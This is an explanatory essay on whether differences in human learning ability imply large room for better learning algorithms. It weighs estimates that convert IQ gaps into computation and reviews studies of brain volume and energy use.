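# Differences in human learning ability as evidence that learning algorithms can be much improved

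## The argument from human differences to better learning algorithms

Some people learn far faster than others and keep improving after others have stopped, yet human brains are similar in size and use energy at similar rates. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the difference must therefore come from how the brain learns, and that a better learning algorithm could get far more out of the same computation. This would give AI developers large gains without more or faster chips.

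The argument runs in five steps:

1. People differ greatly in what they can learn, and in how fast.
2. Their brains differ little in size and energy use.
3. So the difference lies in how the brain learns.
4. So better learning is possible at equal cost.
5. So the typical brain, and perhaps even the best one, is far from the limit of what its resources allow.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and steps 3 to 5 are inferences. Writers who use the argument seldom state all five steps, and they rely on different ones.

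### Terms

A *learning algorithm* is the set of rules by which a brain or machine changes itself in response to experience, as distinct from what it has already learned. The distinction is easy to state and surprisingly easy to lose. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has an example small enough to compute. A predictor watches a coin that may not be fair. It follows Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

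(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any toss, and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A second predictor uses the same rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so its first estimate is 73/100. If the coin really does land heads 73 per cent of the time, this predictor is ahead from the first toss, and its whole advantage is *initial knowledge*, meaning what a learner can already do when measured practice begins. A predictor that can also spot a pattern, such as strict alternation of heads and tails, has a better learning algorithm, because it learns something from the same tosses that Laplace's rule never picks up. Someone who only counts correct guesses could easily mistake initial knowledge for a better learning algorithm.

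The *learning rate* is improvement per unit of practice or instruction. If one pupil goes from 40 to 50 marks in ten lessons and another goes from 70 to 80 in the same ten lessons, they have the same learning rate, even though the second knows more throughout. A *learned strategy* is a technique that someone acquires by training, such as a memory method, without changing their learning algorithm. *Brain hardware* means the brain's physical properties, such as volume, neuron count, wiring, signal speed and energy supply.

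An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten. *Effective compute* is the amount of computation a fixed reference algorithm would need to get the same result. If a new algorithm achieves with one unit of computation what the reference algorithm achieves with ten, effective compute has risen by one OOM on the same hardware. *Algorithmic headroom* is the improvement that better algorithms could bring with the same computation and data.

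IQ test makers convert raw scores so that the average is 100 and the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130. An IQ score therefore gives a person's place among other people and does not measure an amount of anything, so it is meaningless to say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. A gap of 30 points alone does not show whether the higher scorer learns a tenth faster or ten times faster. Working that out requires a separate quantity with a true zero, such as the hours of teaching that each person needs to reach a set standard. A 2025 estimate that converts 100 IQ points into a gain of 3 to 10 times has to link IQ points to a quantity of this kind.

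### Where the argument comes from

One source of the argument is a drawing of the range of intelligence. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, traces it to Yudkowsky's essay "My Childhood Role Model". Yudkowsky puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, in a narrow band on a long line, whereas people commonly picture them at opposite ends. Human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals or with other possible brains, and on this view the gap between the two men looks vast only because humans are the ones judging it.

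At first sight the drawing fits badly with step 1, which has people differing greatly. AI Impacts helps here by separating performance from development effort, that is, from how hard it would be to build a machine that performs at a given level. Two people can be far apart in performance and close together in design, and the argument from human differences depends on exactly that combination. On performance, AI Impacts disagrees with the narrow band. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. It also warns that multiples like this may reflect non-cognitive skills, learning, or a mix of separate abilities that barely correlate, and it draws no conclusion about how far above humans intelligence could reach. (How quickly AI crosses the human range is a separate question: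 AI Impacts counts about forty years for chess programs, a figure that reflects the pace of research as well as the width of the range.)

The drawing has no numbers on it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report on how much a mind could gain by using its abilities to improve itself, makes a fuller case. Its human example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose scientific output was well over twice that of an average person of his day, though he did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that "other factors", rather than small differences in brain size, can greatly raise scientific productivity without much more brain. This one case covers steps 1 to 4, but schooling, temperament, choice of problems and good colleagues are also "other factors", so the learning algorithm is only one of several possible explanations.

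Yudkowsky's main support for headroom above the human level is how poorly the brain does some tasks given its computing power, rather than differences between people. He points out that most humans cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although by a crude estimate the brain performs 10^16 operations per second. He also compares the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Rybka 3.0, a chess program that plays far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second. On those figures, the program uses about 3.6 million times fewer operations, a difference of between six and seven orders of magnitude. But Kasparov's brain did not evolve to play chess, and Yudkowsky himself calls it amazingly efficient to have competed with a machine at all. Programmers also wrote Rybka, so the comparison covers only the computation a finished system needs to play chess and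 doesn't measure how much a system would need to learn it.

Yudkowsky also argues, more generally, that nobody knows of a reason why building minds should become sharply harder just past the human level. That is fair, but the absence of a known reason is weak support for any particular amount of room for improvement.

In the same report, Yudkowsky makes a point about evolution that complicates step 3, though he makes it for another purpose. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated mechanism whose parts depend on one another can evolve only if nearly everyone carries those parts. Individuals differ in a "surface froth" of variants that work independently. If so, two people probably run the same learning algorithm with somewhat different settings, rather than different algorithms as two computer programs can. Step 3 may survive in that weaker form, but differences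 in settings are a poor guide to how much a redesign would improve learning. A redesign might improve it far more, or the existing design might already be close to the best possible.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala draws on the psychology of expertise. On the account he adopts, experts use practice with good feedback to build mental representations that let them see at once what a situation calls for. But practice does not seem to be the only factor, since some people learn faster from the same experiences, notice patterns sooner and keep improving after others level off. Sotala finds no consensus on why, but the most likely contributors are working memory (how much a person can hold in mind at once), control of attention and long-term memory.

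His most concrete case is a study by Gary McPherson and James Renwick of children learning musical instruments. Some of the children made far fewer mistakes on their second run through a piece than on their first. Slower learners seemed not to notice their mistakes, or not to remember them when they played the piece again. This looks like a real difference in how learners use errors. But children who had already played another instrument also learned faster, and McPherson and Renwick suggest that this was partly because they could read notation automatically, which left working memory free for the new instrument. So initial knowledge can raise the learning rate itself, and matching learners only on their starting score in the new skill does not necessarily remove the influence of what they already knew.

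Sotala then asks whether the benefits of intelligence tail off within the human range. He draws on a long-running study of mathematically and verbally gifted young people in the United States. Among participants in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3 per cent of the highest quarter later held tenure at a top-50 American university, against 0.4 per cent of the lowest quarter. He concludes that greater ability continues to bring benefits, though tenure is a career outcome and a rather distant proxy for learning. He leaves open whether returns diminish sharply near the human level, and allows that they may have been diminishing all along. But he thinks a sharp drop near the human level would be an odd coincidence, since human intelligence seems to be limited by unrelated factors: the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs, the speed of nerve signals and the space that wiring takes up.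 These are limits of brain hardware, though. If they are what holds people back, a machine could overcome them with more or faster hardware, and the gain would not come from a better learning algorithm.

### Rival explanations

Each of the usual alternatives strikes the argument at a particular step.

| Rival explanation | What it holds | Step it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Fast learners already knew more when the measuring began | 3: the learning rules may be the same |
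| Practice | Fast learners put in more hours, or better ones | 3: they had more data to learn from |
| Motivation | Fast learners attend more closely and give up later | 3: the same rules received more and better input |
| Specialisation | Strength in one field comes at the expense of others | 4: the gain has a cost |
| Brain hardware | Brains differ in ways that size and energy use do not reveal | 2: the brains were not equal |
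| Harmful mutations | Low performers carry more damage to a shared design | 5: the best brains may be close to what the design allows |

Differences in prior knowledge, practice and motivation can exist alongside differences in learning algorithms, so the useful question is how much of the gap between people the first three explain. Practice has the best-known advocates. Some readers take research on *deliberate practice* (structured practice aimed at improving performance, usually with feedback) to suggest that talent hardly matters. Sotala replies that the concept applies only in fields with objective measures of performance, highly developed expertise and active competition, which excludes most ordinary jobs, including engineering and management. But this reply does not count against the practice explanation in fields such as chess, which are the ones where researchers can measure learning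 with some precision.

On hardware, Yudkowsky and Sotala both accept that brain size is correlated with test scores, and they cite coefficients of about 0.3 and 0.4. Yudkowsky cautions that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could explain part of the link. Sotala suggests that differences in working memory may be closer to software, since they may reflect how well a person separates relevant from irrelevant information. But he connects that ability with the structure of brain networks, and wiring is hardware by the definition above. Hardware and algorithm are hard to separate in a brain, which makes step 3 less certain.

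Specialisation can apply to individuals or to the whole species. A person may excel at mathematics because their brain gives it resources that other abilities then lack. At the level of the species, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argues that all known intelligent systems are highly specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised "in the problem of being human". He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. If he is right, a brain might be near its limit for human problems, and an algorithm that looked better would merely suit different ones. This species-level specialisation bears on step 5.

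MIRI replies that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, most of which have no pattern, whereas the actual world is full of regularities. Laplace's rule again shows that a predictor can be general and lose little accuracy. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is unbeatable on a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred tosses, and also copes with a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. MIRI also sees no reason to think that the human motor cortex, which controls movement, marks the limit of what is possible. Evolution never had to prepare people for an octopus's body, so the lack of an evolved solution does not show that none exists. This argument works well against the claim that better learning is impossible, but it does not show how large any improvement could be.

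### The best person and the limit

Step 5 combines two conclusions that need separate support. The first is that the average person learns less well than the best person, and the second is that the best person learns less well than is possible. Discussions often move from the first to the second, but evidence of differences between people, however strong, cannot establish the second by itself.

According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly identical designs. Nobody can work out from those ratios how much faster than the champion a human body could run. With electric motors the limit is known, because no motor can turn more than 100 per cent of its electricity into motion. Suppose that an ordinary motor in a workshop manages 45 per cent, and that the best one,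 of the same model but better kept, manages 90 per cent. The best motor is twice as efficient as the ordinary one, but it can improve by only a ninth.

In general, the room above a typical learner is the product of two ratios:

limit / typical = (best / typical) × (limit / best)

For the motors that is 2 × 1.11, or about 2.2. Comparisons between people can at most measure the ratio of best to typical, and only after accounting for rival explanations of that gap. The ratio of limit to best could be close to 1 or enormous without changing the gap between people. If a machine learned about as well as an average person, the human gap would point to an attainable gain. Once the machine matched the best human learners, any further gain would depend entirely on the ratio of limit to best.

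## A 2025 estimate that turns 100 IQ points into a tenfold gain

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how large a gain the differences in human learning ability represent. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all the research at an AI company and kept improving their own software while the stock of chips stayed the same. The answer depends partly on how much the software can improve before it reaches its limit. To estimate this, Davidson and Houlden add the gap between future AI systems and human learners to the gap between human learners and the limit.

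They estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 operations. They guess that an AI system able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 operations to train, and assume that, once trained, it gets as much out of each operation as a human expert does. On those figures human learning is 10,000 times more efficient, or four OOMs, which they widen to a range of two to six. They see room for another 4 to 10 OOMs above human lifetime learning, an estimate that draws on the differences between people.

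### Seven sources of improvement

The 4 to 10 OOMs come from seven separate guesses.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
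| Variation between humans | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements in the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Raw total | | 4 to 14 |
| Total after a cut for double counting | | 4 to 10 |

The largest figure rests on Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb from research on language models. By this rule, a model should train on about 20 words or word fragments for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one data point per second. The brain then gets 10^9 data points in 30 years, but under the rule it would need 2 × 10^15, two million times as many. They calculate in an appendix that a model with a better balance of size and data could match the brain with about 4.5 orders of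 magnitude less training computation. They acknowledge that the rule may not apply to brains at all.

The other guesses are based on less arithmetic. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and most teaching material could be much better. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only local information. Evolution searches blindly, and the human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, which limits how complicated a learning algorithm it can encode. People working together have to communicate in language, while copies of an AI system might exchange their internal states directly.

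Davidson and Houlden's estimate hardly depends on variation between humans, which adds only half an OOM to one OOM. Without it, the raw total would be 3.5 to 13 OOMs, and the top of that range would still exceed their cap of 10. Three of the other sources concern data, so not all of the 4 to 10 OOMs is algorithmic headroom, which is defined with data held fixed. Without those three, the raw total is 2 to 5.5 OOMs, and human variation contributes no more to that than better coordination does.

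Davidson and Houlden cut the figure from 14 to 10 as a judgement, because the high end seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. The gain from human variation is an obvious candidate for overlap, since whatever makes some brains learn better may partly fix the same flaws that a redesigned algorithm would remove.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12 OOMs for software. It takes the range of 4 to 10 OOMs directly from Davidson and Houlden and adds 5 for the gap between a future AI model and human learning, so it is not an independent check on their estimate.

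### How firm the ranges are

In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers questioned its ranges. One asked why fundamental improvements should multiply gains by 3 to 30 rather than by 300 or 3 million, given that known physical limits barely constrain the figure. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible gains, asked them to guess the sizes, and had others review the results. He agreed that a much wider range would be fair.

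Another commenter added up the seven upper figures and got 14 OOMs instead of the paper's 12. Davidson corrected the sum but left the final range at 4 to 10. He also reran the model with an upper limit of 16 OOMs above human learning. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year barely changed, while the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by roughly 10 percentage points, from about 15 per cent. The single OOM from human variation can hardly affect the three-year forecast, since six extra OOMs changed it so little.

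The authors added warnings after this exchange. They now call the distance to the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty" and accept that physical constraints and fundamental improvements could each be worth more than the upper figures they gave. But in the same discussion Davidson defended a few of the estimates, including the one for human variation, as better grounded because a reader can see roughly where the numbers come from. The corrections did not change the human variation estimate of 3 to 10 times.

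### From IQ points to computation

The upper figure of 10 comes from a footnote. Davidson and Houlden estimate, from a rough calculation in a linked spreadsheet, that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points then needs 100/30, or about 3.3, doublings, and 2^3.3 is about 10. At the same rate, the lower figure of 3 would correspond to only about 48 points, so the range of 3 to 10 allows for some doubt about the rate or the 100 points.

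A gain of 100 points is 6.7 standard deviations. If scores followed the normal curve that far out, about one person in 76 billion would be that far above average, so we have no useful observations of such a gap. Davidson and Houlden get the 100-point figure by imagining a person with all the best genetic variants, plus further changes of the same kind, which assumes that the variants can be combined. At the same rate, someone 15 points ahead would learn as if they had 1.4 times the computation.

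Ryan Greenblatt sets out a similar calculation step by step in a footnote to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He wants to know how far AI systems would pull ahead of the best human experts as their software improved, so he asks how many SDs of ability one OOM of computation buys:

1. One SD of human brain volume is about 12 per cent.
2. Growing a brain tenfold in steps of 12 per cent takes ln 10 / ln 1.12, or about 20, steps. One OOM is therefore 20 SDs of volume, if computation is proportional to volume.
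3. One SD of brain volume goes with about 0.3 SD of IQ.
4. One OOM therefore buys 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ.

At that rate, 100 points requires 6.7/6, or 1.1, OOMs, which is about 13 times the computation. Davidson and Houlden's rate is 6.6 SDs per OOM, so the two footnotes give nearly the same rate.

Greenblatt treats the figure of 6 SDs per OOM as uncertain. His calculation makes brains ten times larger without giving them more experience, whereas developers who train AI models well increase size and data together, so a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the computation. Counting the tenfold brain as a 100-fold increase halves the rate to 3 SDs per OOM. Larger brains may also have more synapses for their volume. If 12 per cent more volume brought 19 per cent more synapses, he estimates that this alone would lower the rate from 6 to 5 SDs, although his own inputs give about 4. Brain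 size may also correlate with IQ partly because ageing and harmful mutations reduce both, in which case a larger brain raises IQ less than the correlation suggests. But a brain that got more data as it grew would gain more than it would from size alone. His overall range from brain size is 2 to 6 SDs per OOM. At 2 SDs, a gain of 100 points corresponds to about 2,200 times as much computation, compared with 13 times at 6 SDs.

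Another source of doubt is how much human brains vary. In *How wide is human level intelligence*, tickybob starts from the number of neurons in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), for which published SDs run from 10 to 17 per cent. He or she then asks how wide the spread would have to be if neuron count alone explained differences in intelligence. If neuron count had the same 0.3 correlation with IQ as brain volume, a gain of 100 IQ points would take about 8 times the computation with an SD of 10 per cent and 33 times with an SD of 17 per cent.

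### What AI models' test scores imply

Greenblatt's other method uses AI models rather than brains. It compares successive models' gains on exams, measured against the known spread of human scores, with the increases in training computation, which are known or can be guessed. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD on the SAT, the American university entrance test, by 1.2 SDs on the law school test and by 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam. Greenblatt takes GPT-4 to have had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which suggests about 1 SD per OOM. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 SD on programming and mathematics contests, and he thinks each step took roughly ten times more computation in the final stage of training.

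His best guess is 1.2 SDs per OOM, slightly above these results because he gives some weight to brain size and other evidence. At that rate, gaining 100 IQ points takes 5.6 OOMs, or about 360,000 times as much computation. He assumes the same OOM also brings three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, so an OOM used only to increase ability might raise it slightly more.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, gives a higher rate. During one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best, while the total computation used grew less than threefold. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs, which naively implies 4 SDs per OOM, but he warns that comparing two moments in a single run can make progress look too fast.

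*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, uses a different method. AI models typically go from failing most of a benchmark to passing most of it over about a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a typical IQ question, people go from a 10 per cent to a 90 per cent chance of success over about 50 IQ points. Equating the two widths gives 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, with a range of 25 to 100. One commenter objected that designers make benchmarks hard enough that models won't pass them too soon, so the width may reflect the design of the tests. The author replied that the curves are simplest on a logarithmic scale, which supports using that scale but doesn't answer the objection about the width.

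The same essay cites TrackingAI, a project that gives IQ tests to AI models. On questions kept off the internet, the models' scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and 2026, while effective compute grew by about one OOM a year. That is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs, or 18 points.

| Basis for the conversion | IQ points per OOM | Computation worth 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote in Davidson and Houlden | 100 | 10 times |
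| Brain volume, Greenblatt | 90 | 13 times |
| Brain volume with data scaled up too, Greenblatt | 45 | 170 times |
| Width of test curves, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* | 50 | 100 times |
| Best guess, mainly from AI test scores, Greenblatt | 18 | 360,000 times |

### Why the answers differ so much

Part of the difference is arithmetic. If one OOM buys k SDs, then 100 points is worth

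10^(6.7/k)

times the computation. Because k sits in the exponent, dividing it by five raises the answer to the fifth power, and 13 to the fifth power is about 370,000. A modest disagreement about the rate becomes an enormous one about the gain.

Effective compute is only defined relative to a reference algorithm, and the conversions also use different ones. The brain-size calculation uses a human brain that gets bigger, and the exam calculation uses the training method for recent AI models. A change that added 100 IQ points could therefore be worth 13 times the computation by the first standard and 360,000 times by the second without contradiction.

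Applying a figure from one standard to the other causes problems. Davidson and Houlden convert their OOMs into years of AI progress at one OOM a year, because effective compute for training AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. That makes the 100 points equal to one year of progress. At Greenblatt's rate, which comes mainly from AI models, the same 100 points would equal five or six years. Elsewhere, the paper uses Greenblatt's work on AI models to describe what a millionfold increase in effective compute would bring. Greenblatt estimates a gain of 7.2 SDs, or 108 IQ points if a profession's SD is as wide as the general population's, plus many more copies and higher speed. The footnote equates nearly the same gain in ability with one OOM, while a millionfold increase is six.

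There are reasons to distrust both extremes. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* treats the TrackingAI rate as a lower bound because AI models are very uneven. A model that has mastered some kinds of question but still fails others gains slowly on the test as a whole. A higher rate would reduce the figure of hundreds of thousands. And if shared causes account for part of the link between brain size and IQ, the figure of 13 is too low. Greenblatt expects the returns for AI to move closer to those for brains once AI is well beyond human ability. A figure between tens and thousands seems more believable than either extreme, but none of these methods measures it directly.

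### Hardware prices and algorithmic gains

The brain-size conversion treats IQ points as the result of having a larger brain, but the argument from human differences depends on the points coming from better learning. The conversion can still be used to measure the value of a better algorithm. If doubling the brain adds 30 points, an algorithm that added 30 points without a larger brain would be worth a factor of two. But this does not show that anyone's points came from a better algorithm.

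Suppose, in the extreme case, that brain volume explained every difference in IQ. One OOM would then correspond to 20 SDs, and the formula would give about a 2.1-fold gain for 100 points, even though the true gain from algorithms would be zero.

The actual correlation is far weaker. At 0.3, people 100 IQ points above average should have brains about 2 SDs, or 25 per cent, larger than average. Extra volume would then account for a factor of 1.25 in the tenfold gain, leaving a factor of eight for everything else that differs between people. Better learning rules are one candidate. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* also suggests better training, better innate starting points, and a larger share of neurons devoted to abstract thought. The last is a different use of the hardware and might take resources from other abilities.

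Davidson and Houlden's largest factor is also hard to reconcile with large IQ gains from a bigger brain. If the brain has far too little data for its number of synapses, as Chinchilla scaling implies, then adding synapses without adding data should help very little. Either Chinchilla scaling fails for brains, which would undercut up to 5 of the 14 OOMs, or much of the correlation between brain size and IQ has some other cause, which would undercut the conversion of 100 IQ points into a tenfold gain.

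*Scaling laws vs individual differences*, another LessWrong essay, starts from the same mismatch. In machine learning, each further improvement requires multiplying the size of the model or its data. Human brains differ less than twofold in volume, so if they followed the same pattern, people should differ only slightly in ability. Yet IQ scores seem to reflect large differences in what people can do. The essay's author suggests that a small improvement in underlying ability may bring many new tasks within reach at once, and that test designers choose tasks on which people differ. If so, 100 IQ points could correspond to only a small gain in underlying ability, and therefore in effective compute.

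One commenter on that essay doubts that comparing individual brains can reveal a scaling curve, because it would be like comparing training runs in which every setting differed slightly and some of the chips multiplied incorrectly. Another argues that motivation changes the data a person learns from, since a child who thinks about mathematics at every spare moment practices far more than his classmates. The author replies that general ability is partly separate from interest in any one subject.

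The essay does accept that genes may alter, for example, how the timing of nerve signals affects the strength of a synapse. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of one shared algorithm with different settings, and many small shifts of this kind would also fit the smooth spread of IQ scores. But the essay also points out that large AI models usually tolerate small changes in their settings. If brains are equally tolerant, such differences could explain only a little of the remaining factor of eight.

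## Brain size and energy use in people of different ability

Step 2 of the argument is that able and ordinary people have brains of nearly the same size that use nearly the same amount of energy. Researchers have tested the claim about size far more thoroughly than the claim about energy. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, anatomists in Europe and Russia began collecting the brains of dead scientists and artists in the 1830s but learned little about talent from them. Two examples in Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?*, by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, suggest why. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed 2,021 grams, while the writer Anatole France's weighed only 1,017.

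### How closely brain volume tracks IQ

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) lets researchers measure the brain volume of living people, who can also take IQ tests. The first MRI study, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ among twenty men, on a scale from −1 to 1. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so volume would account for about a quarter of the variation in IQ. Most later studies found much weaker correlations.

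*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis of these studies, covering 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. Among healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, so volume accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ.

An earlier analysis by Gignac and Bates estimated the true correlation at about 0.40. They argued that poor tests hide part of the relationship, and that many samples contain too narrow a range of ability. If nearly everyone in a study is a university student, for example, IQ varies less than in the population, and the correlation shrinks. Pietschnig and colleagues agree that the tests matter. They found 0.31 with the best tests and 0.19 with middling ones, but 0.33 in the seven samples with the weakest tests, so the correlation did not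 rise steadily with test quality. When they applied Gignac and Bates's choices to the larger collection of studies, they got 0.34. None of the 432 defensible versions of the analysis they ran gave more than 0.37.

Older estimates of the correlation between brain size and ability are probably too high, because small early studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The correlations have fallen over the years, and published ones average 0.25, compared with 0.21 for unpublished ones.

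A single large study avoids some of these problems. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) analysed data from 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Each person had a brain scan and took at least one of four short tests. The researchers estimated the general ability that the four tests have in common, which removes much of the random error in any one test, and found that this ability had a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume.

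| Analysis | People | Correlation | Variation in IQ accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Bates, all their samples | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gignac and Bates, their estimate for the best tests | not stated separately | 0.40 | 16% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Cox and colleagues | 18,426 | 0.28 | 8% |

The last two rows overlap because about 8,000 of the healthy people in the pooled analysis came from the UK Biobank study. A figure between 0.24 and 0.3 still seems safe to assume, though very good tests might give a somewhat higher one.

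A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in IQ unexplained. In the UK Biobank data, the average brain volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with an SD of 111, or 9.5 per cent. Someone with an IQ of 130, which is two SDs above average, should have a brain about 0.55 SDs, or 5 per cent, larger than average. Someone whose brain is two SDs larger than average should score only about 8 IQ points above average. If everyone had the same brain volume, the SD of IQ would fall only from 15 points to about 14.4.

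Comparing men and women makes brain volume look like an even weaker measure of ability. Cox and colleagues cite a difference of 1.41 SDs in average brain volume, with men's brains being larger, but little or no difference in average intelligence. If volume predicted IQ between the sexes as it does within each sex, men would average about 6 points more. Koch reports that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain responsible for perception, memory, language and reasoning, has 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women. Some other property of the brain presumably makes up for the difference.

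Step 2 therefore holds up well for brain size. More able people have slightly larger brains on average, but the difference is far too small to explain the difference in ability.

### Whether a larger brain raises IQ

A correlation of 0.24 could arise even if brain size had no effect on IQ. For example, some families may feed their children better and also teach them more. Comparing siblings removes that explanation, because they grow up in the same household. If brain size itself affects IQ, the sibling with the larger brain should tend to have the higher IQ.

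Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, compared brain size and general cognitive ability within 36 pairs of siblings and found a correlation of essentially zero. They suggested that environmental differences between families contribute to the correlation usually found, and that the direct biological link might be quite small.

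With only 36 pairs, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that includes many twins and siblings, it found a correlation of 0.18 within families after correcting for measurement error. Among 2,698 people from a study of Minnesota families, it found a correlation of 0.19 between head circumference and IQ. A study with 36 pairs would miss a true correlation of 0.18 about four times out of five, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

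Sibling comparisons should also remove any correlation between brain size and intelligence that comes only from who marries whom. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their descendants would inherit genes for both, and the two traits would go together in the population even if neither affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who gets a gene for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to get an unrelated gene for higher IQ.

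IQ might still affect brain size, or something else that differs between siblings might affect both. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) describes a genetic test of these possibilities. If brain size affects IQ, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, at least slightly, but a variant can raise IQ without enlarging the brain. The data fit this pattern. All 24 variants with the clearest links to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, while only 151 (62 per cent) of the 243 variants with the clearest links to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction.

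The result of 24 out of 24 has since weakened, as larger studies found more variants for brain size. Lee and Morris think that volume may be a proxy for some other property, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. The evidence seems to fit best with a modest causal effect of brain size, or of something closely related to it. But a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in IQ, so most of the variation must have other causes.

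### Energy use

The evidence on energy use is much thinner. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, mostly on activity that continues whatever a person is doing. The neurologist Marcus Raichle estimated in 2006 that the extra energy used for a momentary task may be as little as 0.5 to 1 per cent of the brain's total. Studies of people solving problems therefore concern small changes on top of a large, steady baseline.

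The best-known result is from 1988, when Richard Haier and colleagues injected eight men with a radioactive form of glucose, the brain's main fuel, and then gave them a test of abstract reasoning. A scanner showed where in the brain the glucose had gone. The men with higher scores had used less glucose in the cortex. In 1992 Haier's group scanned eight people before and after several weeks of practice at the computer game Tetris. Their Tetris scores rose about sevenfold, while glucose use in parts of the cortex fell.

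With only eight people, a correlation of −0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to −0.94. The Tetris result is easier to trust because it compares the same people before and after practice, but it also suggests another explanation for the first study. If practice reduces the energy a person's brain uses on a task, the men who found the reasoning test easy may have used less glucose because they were already good at that kind of task.

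Haier's results led to the "neural efficiency" hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent people use less brain activity to do the same work. When Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed the research in 2009, they found support for it mainly on tasks of low to moderate difficulty. On hard tasks, more able people sometimes showed more activity, perhaps because they were still trying when others had given up, so differences in brain activity could reflect effort rather than efficiency.

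Olessia Jouravlev, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern for language when they scanned 17 people who each spoke at least five languages. When these polyglots processed their native language, their language areas responded less strongly and over a smaller extent than other people's did. Their language areas may have been economical from the start, or may have become so through years of learning languages. These scans, too, measured changes in blood oxygen, which are only an indirect sign of energy use.

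None of these studies compares the total energy budgets of fast and slow learners, which is what step 2 is about. They do make it unlikely that able people's ability depends on a much larger energy supply. They are much weaker evidence that able people have a more efficient learning algorithm, because most of them measured people performing a task, not how fast they learned it.

### Why the small differences in size are puzzling

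The measurements of brain volume put numbers on the mismatch between brains and neural networks that the 2022 essay on scaling laws and individual differences describes. The error of a neural network usually falls as a power of its size:

error = A × N^(−α)

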